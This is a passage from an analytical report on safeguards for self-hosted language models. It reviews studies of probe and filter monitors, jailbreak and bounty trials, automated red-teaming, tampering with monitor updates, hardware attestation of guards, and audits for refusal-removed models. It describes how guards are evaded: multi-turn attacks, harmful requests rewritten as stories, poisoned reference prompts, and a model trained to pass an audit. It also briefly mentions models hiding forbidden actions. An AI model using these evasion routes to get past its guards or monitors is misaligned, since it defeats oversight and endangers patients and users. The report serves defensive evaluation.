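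The most useful check is to run stored harmless prompts through the model after every change and count how many the monitor flags. Across 156 tests at different layers, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly indicated such a change in 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified only 2% of those cases. Harmless prompts can't directly measure how well the monitor detects harmful ones, so the hospital also needs a set of labelled harmful prompts. For monitors that read replies, Khatri advises measuring how often verdicts change under the operator's own serving configuration.

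These checks are designed to catch accidental problems. In Shire and Kim's experiments, someone who controlled the update could reduce detection of one category of harm without triggering either the AUROC check or the check on harmless prompts. A check using secret, labelled harmful prompts from each category detected the change, but the researchers devised it after seeing the attack and did not test whether an attacker could evade it. Tampering with 1% of the stored harmless prompts also made the threshold reset nearly useless, so an operator has to protect those prompts as carefully as the probe.

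None of the studies tested an updated monitor against users who write new prompts to get past it. If a probe's AUROC and false-alarm rate stay the same through an upgrade, that shows only that the probe still works on the kinds of prompts in the test set.

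## Red-team trials and production records

In a red-team trial, people or programs try to get harmful answers out of a model and change their approach when an attempt fails. This makes it a harder test than the fixed sets of prompts used in most laboratory work on monitors. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed results for internal monitors on models they host themselves. Cisco has published a trial of eight open-weight models without added guards, which shows how well safety training works by itself.

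### Safety training by itself

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each model 1,024 single prompts chosen at random from Cisco's private collection. They also ran 499 longer conversations, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote messages to advance a harmful aim, adjusting each one to the last reply. These multi-turn attacks succeeded in 25.86% to 92.78% of cases, depending on the model.

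A longer conversation gives the attacker more chances, so some of the increase is plain arithmetic. If every turn were an independent try with success rate p, then n tries would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns. The last column of the table shows what that many independent tries would achieve.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | 5 to 10 independent tries |
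|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 71–92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 60–84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 49–74% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 63–86% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 28–48% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 32–54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 28–48% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 56–81% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to maintain their safeguards over long conversations. That looks right for Qwen3, whose attack success rate in conversations is well above what repeated tries would explain. For DeepSeek, GLM and gpt-oss, repeated tries alone could explain the whole increase. This estimate is rough, because the opening messages of a conversation may be harmless and the two tests used different requests.

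Single-prompt attacks succeeded more often against Gemma than against gpt-oss, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against Gemma least often of all the models. Chang and colleagues attribute this multi-turn resistance to Google's emphasis on safety. But the Gemma model they tested has only 1 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the Qwen model and 70 billion for the Llama model, and it may be too weak to carry out a harmful task over several turns.

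These percentages are less reliable than their two decimal places imply. GPT-3.5 Turbo was both attacker and judge, and the paper warns of errors in both directions. A "failure" could also be fairly mild, such as revealing the model's hidden instructions. Cisco sells guard products and the paper recommends guards of that kind, but the team did not test any model with and without one, so the trial doesn't show how much a guard would help. It does show that a hospital shouldn't let patients use one of these models with only its safety training as protection.

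### A probe in front of a filter

For Anthropic's trial of the guards themselves, Cunningham and colleagues built four successive systems to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first is their version of the company's previous design, in which one filter reads requests and another reads replies. The second replaces both with a single "exchange" filter that reads the reply together with the request. In the third, a smaller filter reads exchanges first and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The fourth replaces the smaller filter with a linear probe.

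In this last system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends the filter about 5.5% of exchanges, those that score above a fairly low threshold. The system then averages the two guards' scores with nearly equal weights. Suppose the probe gives 3, the filter gives −1 and the system blocks anything above 0. The average is about 1, so the system blocks the reply, even though the filter alone would have let it through.

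Averaging the two guards' scores makes sense only if the guards make different mistakes. To check this, the team ranked recorded attack attempts by each guard's score and compared the rankings. The two filters' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's agreed with the larger filter's. Combining the probe with the larger filter also stopped many more of the recorded attacks than either did alone, while combining the two filters helped only a little. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they scored it on, which inflates the results, but only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well.

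This is more encouraging than Karne's finding that guards often miss the same requests. Both results can be true, because rankings that agree less can still agree a good deal. Karne's requests were also reworded to sound mild, which may get them past every kind of guard at once.

The table gives cost relative to the first system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight set questions.

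| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Almost all of the saving comes from removing the small filter, which read all traffic and used about 77% of the third system's compute. The large filter used the remaining 6.4 units on about 10% of traffic. On 5.5% of traffic it would use about 3.5 units, which is the fourth system's total, so the probe adds almost nothing.

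The refusal rate of 0.05% is low, but both intermediate systems refused less. The paper mainly compares its results with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its original system in 2025, and all four systems look good against that figure. Some of the refused exchanges were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the false-alarm rate should be a little below 0.05%. The probe by itself also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the filters did, which a hospital laboratory would notice more than most users would.

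### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Members of the public attacked the systems in these trials for maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe-and-filter system and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. This is a rate of about 5 vulnerabilities per million attempts, compared with 19 per million for the oldest design. Cunningham and colleagues call the probe-and-filter system the most robust of the four.

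A count of one is thin evidence for a ranking. If serious vulnerabilities turn up rarely and independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

A 95% interval for μ excludes values that would make the observed count too surprising. For a count of one, the upper limit is the μ at which the chance of seeing zero or one is 2.5%. Solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives 5.57. The lower limit, 0.025, is the μ at which the chance of seeing one or more is 2.5%. Dividing both limits by the number of attempts gives a range for the rate, and the same method works for the other systems.

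| System | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange filter | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe, then large filter | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The new system's true rate could be a hundredth of the old one's, or about the same. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the two systems can also be compared directly. They yielded 14 serious vulnerabilities in total, and the new system received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of being found in the new system, and the chance of finding at most one of the 14 there would have been about 15%. If the new system had also received 695,000 attempts and yielded four vulnerabilities, at nearly the same rate, the chance of finding so few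 there under the same assumption would have been about 2.5%.

The case for reading replies together with requests is a bit stronger. All three later systems do this, and 993,000 attempts against them produced 8 vulnerabilities in total. If these systems were no harder to break than the oldest one, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 4.5%.

The fairest test of what the probe adds is to compare the fourth system with the third, which has a small filter in the probe's place. If the two were equally robust, a result at least as favourable to the probe as the one observed would occur 51% of the time. The trials therefore show that Anthropic could replace a compute-heavy filter with a probe that needs almost no compute and see no obvious loss of protection, but they don't show that the probe made the system harder to break.

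Even these figures depend on assumptions that the trials cannot support. The attackers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so many of the attempts were probably scripted or small variations on one idea, and far from independent. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, raised the reward for attacks that answered every question, and cut it for attacks that answered only some. The marking schemes would help attackers, but the smaller rewards for partial success might discourage people from reporting attacks that would still have counted as serious, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

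Cunningham and colleagues also stress that no participant found a universal attack on the new system, meaning one that gets the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Participants found none against the third system either, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Google's probe on known and rewritten attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for a different danger, cyberattacks, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only what the user sends. The researchers compared them with Gemini models that were given the same prompt as text and told to judge whether it was harmful. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

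| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | |
| Short, plainly worded attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Red-team set | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
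| Questions about computer security | 6.71% | 14.09% |

The probe and Flash perform equally on plain attacks. The probe misses about a quarter as many known jailbreaks as Flash, but twice as many attacks in the red-team set.

The team made the set of known jailbreaks by mechanically applying each attack method from a published list to a collection of harmful requests, which gave 17,108 test prompts. For the red-team set of 431 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a story in which the harmful task came up naturally. Rewriting could make a request harmless, so another model checked that the reply to the story was at least as harmful as what a Gemini without safety training would give to the original request.

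Kramár and colleagues don't test why the order reverses, but the way the attacks and the probe are built gives a likely reason. A mechanical attack often leaves the original request in the prompt and adds text around it. The selected probe looks for the highest-scoring stretch of tokens, so the added text can't dilute the part that reveals the attack. A linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 70.48% of the same jailbreaks. A story removes the revealing wording, but Flash can still infer the request. The probe was trained on short examples, most of them curated by security experts, and Karne's work suggests that probes trained on plain requests respond largely to blunt wording.

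Thresholds also explain some of the gap. Flash flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the probe did, which gives it an advantage on disguised attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a fairer comparison because it flagged the same share of those questions as the probe, 6.71%. Pro missed 33.87% of the red-team set, which reduces the probe's disadvantage from 22 percentage points to 9. A variant of the selected probe that combined token scores differently missed only 22.97%, nearly matching Flash, but it flagged 12.75% of the harmless security questions. The team didn't select it because its results varied more between training runs.

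The choice of threshold can also make the probe look far worse. The researchers first set it by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, then raised that to fifty times in a second analysis. The false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, but the probe then missed 69.61% of the red-team set. A busy public service might well prefer the second setting, though a hospital with a few hundred users could accept the extra false alarms of the first.

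Like Anthropic, Google uses a cascade. Flash judges only the cases where the probe is uncertain, and Flash's verdict then replaces the probe's, whereas Anthropic averages the two scores. Google's cascade performed better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

Both designs miss attacks that the probe scores as clearly harmless, because the second guard never sees them. If 1,000 attacks arrive and the probe scores 100 of them below the lower threshold, all 100 get through, even if the second guard would have caught 80 of them. Anthropic limits the damage by sending about 110 exchanges to the second guard for every one it refuses, so an attack must get a very low score from the probe to avoid a second check, as a story that hides its purpose well might.

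### Attackers who adapt

Google's team calls its red-team set "adaptive", but in the final version the attacking model got one try at each request and no feedback. The team had tuned the attacking model's instructions beforehand by automated search, which raised its single-try success rate from 20% to 26%. A try succeeded only if it both got past a monitor and drew out a harmful answer.

The researchers first tried a more elaborate attack, in which the attacking model got up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had passed the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. To their surprise, this did no better than repeating the first try. The result depends as much on the attacker as on the monitor, and a more skilful attacker might learn from the same feedback.

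Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues suggesting that a large reduction may be impossible. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. According to Chang and colleagues, fixed attacks often succeeded close to 0% of the time, while adaptive ones succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts, even a large one, is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined person.

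People with full access to a model have also produced activations that monitors misread, as Shire and Kim did when they controlled an update.

Automation is now making determined attackers easier to imitate. In 2026 Anthropic built a system called Anvil, in which Claude searches for ways past the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company had aimed to have an internal method that matched the combined efforts of its bounty hunters by January 2027. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing Anvil with bounties on its biological-weapons filters that ran from April to September.

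The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that Anvil found a more severe bypass than human testers in 23 of 24 biological comparisons and tied in the other. In cybersecurity tests, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, in half an hour to three and a half hours. In one of the bounties, people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe bypass for one of eight questions.

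The 1,736 hours of human effort from January are therefore weaker evidence of a system's strength than they once were. Cunningham and colleagues' trial is still valid, but an attacker with an automated searcher could get through the equivalent of that effort quickly. Outsiders don't have Anvil, but they do have capable models, some of them open-weight, and the experts who broke Anthropic's third system had already used automated tools.

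Anthropic is also developing monitors that are much more complex than a weighted sum. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company's interpretability team has turned towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Some monitors that Anthropic runs in production already rely on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

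Lindsey's judgment mostly concerns misconduct by the model itself, such as covering up something it was not allowed to do, while Anthropic's probe looks for users who want help with weapons. Still, Anthropic has full access to its models and a whole team for this work, so if it won't rely on these tools yet, a hospital shouldn't either.

### What production records add

Bounty programs show what people can do when paid to attack a system, but companies need live traffic to see what people actually try. The useful signal in that traffic may be spread over many conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude gives a short verdict after each reply on whether the conversation is harmful. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method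 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the ones that most needed human attention.

Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, which itself misses some cases. Anthropic reports that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed, which is more persuasive evidence. A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for blocking replies on a service as large as Anthropic's, but it can work for choosing which conversations a person should review.

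A self-hosted operator could easily copy the method, which needs only the model and a short instruction, but it is less clear whether it would work. Zhang and colleagues find that the verdicts improve as models become more capable, and the models a hospital can run are usually smaller than Claude. The verdict also comes from the same weights as the reply, so if a redistributor has removed the model's refusals, the model may also have stopped classifying conversations as harmful. The published tests cover only Claude with its safety training intact.

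Production records also show guards that weren't running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Cunningham and colleagues also found during development that bugs in the surrounding software were sometimes as effective as a deliberate attack. They recommend testing the whole system as well as the classifier.

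### What carries over to a self-hosted model

The economics carry over best, and a small operator may not need the cascade. A hospital with 1,000 exchanges a day would send 55 to the filter at the 5.5% rate. It could probably afford to filter all 1,000, including any that the cascade's first stage would have failed to flag.

The quality of these monitors is harder to copy. Anthropic trained its probe on a quarter of a large collection of exchanges, labeled by a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, and used a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 as the filter. None of these comes with an open-weight model. Google's team had security experts to write and label examples. A hospital would have to use public datasets and a public filter, and could not count on the same detection rates. Its main worry would probably not be weapons or cyberattacks, and a monitor for dangerous medical advice or leaked patient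 records would need its own training data and trial.

Probes and filters may well make different errors in other settings too, but the evidence comes from one probe, one family of models and one subject, so operators should still test their own probe and filter together.

The vulnerability counts hardly apply to self-hosted open-weight models. Anthropic's bounty hunters couldn't inspect the model or its guards, and Anthropic recorded their attempts, whereas someone attacking a hospital's open-weight model can practice unobserved on the public weights. The bounty hunters found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but the same design could do much worse if its parts were published.

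Attackers who work through text also make the model's answers worse, which a self-hosting operator can avoid. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that had got past their older filters by scrambling what the model reads and writes. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing the refusals from an open-weight model leaves the quality of its answers almost unchanged. The guards in these trials therefore protected against people who had no better option than to scramble the text and accept less accurate answers.

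A newer product, described in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), falls between the two situations. It looks for misuse of Claude spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud, and it has been in public testing since November 2026. It is meant for customers who don't let Anthropic keep their data. So a provider's detection methods can work on records that the customer holds, and a hospital might reasonably want the same for an open-weight model. However, Anthropic still controls Claude and can presumably cut off a customer who misuses it, whereas nobody can cut off someone running a downloaded model.

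None of these trials included an attacker who could switch the guard off. Anthropic had specialists and strong reasons to keep its classifiers on, and the 11-month gap still happened there. A hospital with one administrator could easily go longer without noticing. A simple precaution is to send known test requests through the live system every day from a harmless-looking account, and to have someone other than the administrator confirm that the monitor flagged them.

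## Trials of hardware attestation and audits of altered models

A patient or a regional health authority can't inspect the hospital's server to check whether its guards are on, but they can ask for two kinds of evidence. One is a hardware signature showing that a guard ran before a particular reply, and the other is an audit showing that nobody has removed the model's refusals. Researchers have tried both, so far on a small scale.

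### From a fingerprint to a signature

Attestation relies on hashing, which computes a short string of digits, called a fingerprint, from any file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one.

The chip creates the signature with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

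Suppose the hospital puts its model and text filter into one program and publishes the code. The program loads into an enclave, an isolated part of the machine that its other software can't read or change. The hardware hashes the program as it loads, and the resulting fingerprint is the measurement, m. A patient then asks a question x, such as whether two medicines are safe together, and the program runs the filter and returns a reply r. In the scheme that Jin and colleagues tested, the program also computes

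d = Hash(x, r)

and the hardware signs m and d together. The patient's app checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares m with the fingerprint of the published program. It then hashes the question and reply itself and compares the result with d. If everything matches, the published program produced this reply to this question. Since that program always runs the filter first, the filter must have run.

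This works only if outsiders can rebuild the program from its code and get exactly the same file. Otherwise m shows that the hospital is running some fixed program, but not which one. Trask and colleagues also have each layer of software measure the next before handing over control, so the measurements cover the operating system too. They have the user send a fresh random number that the signed statement must contain, which stops the operator from reusing an old statement.

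### The Proof-of-Guardrail trial

Jin and colleagues built their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can use tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it in an enclave on Amazon's cloud with two guards, Llama Guard 3 and a fact-checker called Loki that looks up claims on the web.

To simulate cheating, the researchers changed a line of the guard's code in 10 runs, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time. This mostly shows that they implemented the cryptography correctly, because the comparisons made during verification are designed to catch such changes. They did not test whether a developer could cheat by finding a weakness in the unmodified program.

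| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply in the content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Reply in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing took another 0.1 seconds. These delays are tolerable in a chat. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the whole guard program and its operating system have to fit in memory. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The ratio is a poor guide for a hospital that hosts its own model, because neither machine ran a language model and OpenClaw's replies came from GPT-5.1 over the internet. Such a hospital pays for graphics processors anyway, so attestation should add a much smaller share to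 its bill.

The attestation worked much better than the filter it attested. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe cases, and the replies in the cases it missed would still carry valid signatures. A signature can show which filter ran, but not how well that filter suits the messages it receives. Llama Guard 3 did much better on the plainly worded prompts in Llorente-Saguer's tests and worse on the reworded prompts in Mishra and colleagues' tests.

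Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, at a provider that the program contacted over the internet. The signature shows that the program asked for a verdict and acted on it, but the user has to trust that the provider ran the real Llama Guard. In the Telegram demonstration, the signed statement covered the reply but not the question, so an operator could present a genuine reply, such as "yes, that dose is safe", as the answer to a different question.

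### What the user still has to trust

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". The hardware signs the guard program's fingerprint even if the program contains a bug or a backdoor, so someone still has to read the code, including its error handling. If the hospital's program sends replies unfiltered when the filter times out, those replies can still carry a valid signature.

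Settings need the same attention, because an administrator can raise a threshold stored in a file outside the measured program without changing m. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proposes that operators sign fingerprints of the model, the serving code, the sampling settings and any rules for steering or filtering, along with the time. Nobody has tested this, but it could let a hospital keep its probe's weights and threshold private, because a fingerprint of the file that holds them need not reveal either. An auditor who has inspected the file could still confirm that the hospital is using it.

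The measurement also covers only the program as it loaded, so it does not show later changes. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, where an administrator could change the code after the hardware had signed its fingerprint. Enclaves therefore need an operating system with such access disabled. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report that attestation of graphics processors has the same weakness. Their prototype also tracks which instructions the software executes, but they tested it on a small embedded board. It assumes that the operating system has not been tampered with, so it would not restrain a hostile administrator.

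The hardest problem for self-hosted models is physical access. Chip makers designed enclaves mainly for cloud customers, who distrust the software on a rented machine but trust the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware. Intel and AMD explicitly exclude such tampering from their guarantees, and researchers have done it with equipment costing less than $1,000, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud*. A cloud company would risk its reputation by attacking its own machines. But a hospital that hosts its own model has physical access to the server, and the signature is supposed to confirm the hospital's own claims.

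An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues add a second signature from a security chip certified by the data centre's owner, and link the two signatures so that a user can tell both came from the same machine. They built a working version on Google Cloud. A hospital that wants to convince outsiders may therefore do better with a rented machine in a known data centre than with one on its own premises. The enclave's encryption should keep patient records hidden from the cloud company, but the hospital gives up physical custody of the machine.

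The chip maker's security can also fail. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the secret behind the signatures from first-generation AMD chips of this kind, which made it possible to forge attestation statements. A verifier should reject outdated chips and firmware.

### No trial yet of an internal monitor on a graphics processor

No published trial appears to have attested an internal monitor running on a graphics processor. Such a monitor is harder to attest than a text filter because it runs inside the serving engine. The measurement would have to cover the engine, the probe's weights and, with a library like Khatri's, the settings file that determines which layers and tokens the probe reads.

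Suitable hardware is already on sale. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup with two signed statements, one from the main processor about the software and one from the graphics processor about itself. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the graphics processor's statement identifies only that processor's firmware and driver. Evidence about the model and the probe would therefore have to come from the main processor's statement.

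The closest research is *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that attests operations such as fine-tuning a model or holding a chat session. The system runs on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. In principle, the measured software could include a probe.

A pilot that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026 shows how much can remain unverified even with well-funded partners. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud and tested it with secret prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. An enclave was meant to keep the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the testers, and it attested an evaluation rather than a runtime guard.

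Google did not have time to rewrite all its proprietary code for running the model, so the testers could not inspect everything. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build uses private keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, so Google supplied the model, the machine and part of the verification. The testing organisation, AVERI, knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. A hospital running an open-weight model on open-source software would avoid that problem. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review, not the extra computing.

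*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates attestation on AI chips as still needing research before regulators could rely on it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of overseeing models in use and found commercial technology for 15 of them, but considers them ready only where the organisation running the model cooperates. Ansari considers none adequate against a state that runs the model and wants to cheat.

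### Comparing an edited model with its original

If the weights on the hospital's server have the same fingerprint as the developer's release, nobody has edited them. But many operators want an edited copy, such as one that a redistributor has fine-tuned on medical text, and any edit changes the fingerprint. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes an audit for such copies, designed mainly so that model-sharing sites can screen uploads.

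The audit compares a copy with a trusted original in two ways. The first uses activations. Hurtado runs 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts through each model and measures how far apart the two groups lie along the original's refusal direction:

gap ratio = gap in the copy / gap in the original

Suppose harmful prompts average 4 along this direction in the original model and harmless ones average 1, a gap of 3. In a copy with refusals removed, the averages might be 1.3 and 1, a gap of 0.3. The ratio of the copy's gap to the original's is then 0.1. For an intact copy, the ratio is near 1.

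The second comparison uses the weights. Hurtado subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, splits the difference into separate patterns of change with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and calculates the strongest pattern's share:

concentration = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Patterns with strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give a value of 9/(9 + 1 + 1), or 0.82, while four equally strong patterns give 0.25. Refusal removal tends to produce a high value because it makes much the same change throughout the model. Harmless fine-tuning usually spreads its changes across more patterns.

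Hurtado puts both measures on a common scale and adds them, so that a low gap ratio and a high concentration both raise the score. The test set had 57 altered models and 37 harmless edited ones, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and a DeepSeek version of Qwen. To simulate a new family, Hurtado left one family out when setting the threshold, then tested the threshold on that family.

| Measure | AUROC, all families | Detection rate, unseen family | False-alarm rate, unseen family |
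|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ratio | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Concentration | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

The two measures miss different models. The gap ratio tracks only one direction, so it can miss a copy whose refusals someone removed along several. The concentration of the weight changes catches many of these copies, but it also reacts to some harmless edits. With a threshold set on all families, the combined audit wrongly flagged 3 of 26 fine-tuned models and 2 of 9 merges (models made by combining the weights of several others).

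Extra safety training could cause more false alarms. In one check, a copy to which Hurtado had added refusals got the highest possible concentration. None of the 37 harmless models had received such training, so the 11% false-alarm rate is probably too low for a site that hosts many safety-hardened models. The sample is also small, with 95% intervals of 81% to 96% for detection and 3% to 22% for false alarms.

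### An honest reference and a determined owner

The audit's reliability depends on its reference copy. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake does little harm. When Hurtado compared an altered Qwen3 chat model with the base model instead of the original chat model, concentration fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the altered model. However, a reference that someone has deliberately tampered with can make an altered copy look normal. Auditors should therefore get the original from its developer, with a signed fingerprint, and never from the person who uploaded the copy.

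A determined owner can also train an altered model to pass the audit, which Hurtado calls "effective triage, not tamper-proofing". Hurtado did this with one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It kept most of its ability, scoring 58% instead of 59% on general knowledge and 51% instead of 57% on mathematics. Nobody has measured how much harder this would be with a larger model.

However, that same model gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts in a final test, so sending it those prompts would have been enough to catch it. Hurtado used a similar test to decide which models counted as altered, with the text filter Qwen3Guard judging their replies to harmful prompts. A test of replies would automatically do well against those labels, so the study can't show which check is better, and it is hard to say how much the audit adds.

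The audit should help most when testing a model's replies would miss the alteration, for example if the model refuses ordinary test questions but complies when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Hurtado did not test any such models. A hospital considering a redistributor's copy should use both checks, since each can catch something the other misses.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a model-sharing site receives 1,000 uploads and 50 of them have had their refusals removed. At the rates for unseen families, the audit catches about 45 of the 50. It also flags 11% of the 950 harmless uploads, or about 105. Of roughly 150 flags, only 45 are right, which is 30%. If a is the share of uploads that are altered, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

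share of flags that are right = aD / (aD + (1 − a)F)

The 5% is only an example, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Altered uploads per 1,000 | Caught | False flags | Flags that are right | Altered share of unflagged uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 109 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 45 | 105 | 30% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 450 | 55 | 89% | 10% |

The AUROC is 0.95 in every row because it doesn't depend on how common altered models are. The audit's own rates are also uncertain. With 50 altered uploads, between 16% and 63% of flags would be correct, depending on where the two rates fall within their intervals.

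A site that deleted every flagged upload in the middle row would remove more than two harmless models for each altered one. Hurtado instead recommends that a person review each flagged model, and the reviewer could start by sending it harmful prompts. A clean result is more informative because it lowers the chance that an upload is altered from 5% to 0.6%, which helps a hospital deciding whether to download a single model. These figures assume that uploaders aren't trying to beat the audit, but some will try once a large site adopts it.

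### Proving that an add-on hides nothing from a monitor

Redistributors often publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights for use with a public model, instead of a full copy of the model. An adapter could carry hidden behaviour that the hospital's monitor can't detect. For example, adding (1, 2, 0) to the activations doesn't change the toy probe's score, so the probe couldn't detect an adapter that responds only to changes in that direction.

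Searching for activity in such directions doesn't work, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) argue in *ServeGuard*, because honest adapters use them too. One monitor they study covers only 128 of the 768 dimensions in the activations of GPT-2, an old and small model. They propose that the publisher build the adapter so that it reads activations only through what the monitor reads, and then prove it:

A = C × M

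M describes what the monitor reads, A describes what the adapter reads, and C is a set of numbers the publisher chooses. For the toy probe, M is (2, −1, 2), so A must be a multiple of it, such as (4, −2, 4). The hidden direction then has no effect on the adapter, because (4 × 1) + (−2 × 2) + (4 × 0) = 0. The publisher can keep A and C private by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Each proof took 6 to 48 seconds to produce and less than 0.35 seconds to check. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, adapters built this way kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness.

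The proof covers only the adapter, so the public model may still have blind spots of its own, and the monitor may still be bad at detecting harm. The proof also does not show that the hospital is running the monitor; attestation is meant to show that.

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a way to connect such checks. A trusted authority publishes a list of fingerprints known to have some property, and a verifier accepts only signatures that match an entry. A health authority could publish one list of models that have passed an audit and another of guard programs it has reviewed. The patients' app would then refuse any reply whose signature didn't match both lists, though nobody appears to have built such a system.

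## Observations of self-hosted servers and model-sharing sites

Most self-hosted models run where outsiders can't see them. Outsiders can see only servers that accept requests from anyone and models that people publish. Security companies, academics and journalists have counted both. These counts are a fair guide to how common exposed servers and altered models are, but a much weaker guide to harm.

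### Servers open to strangers

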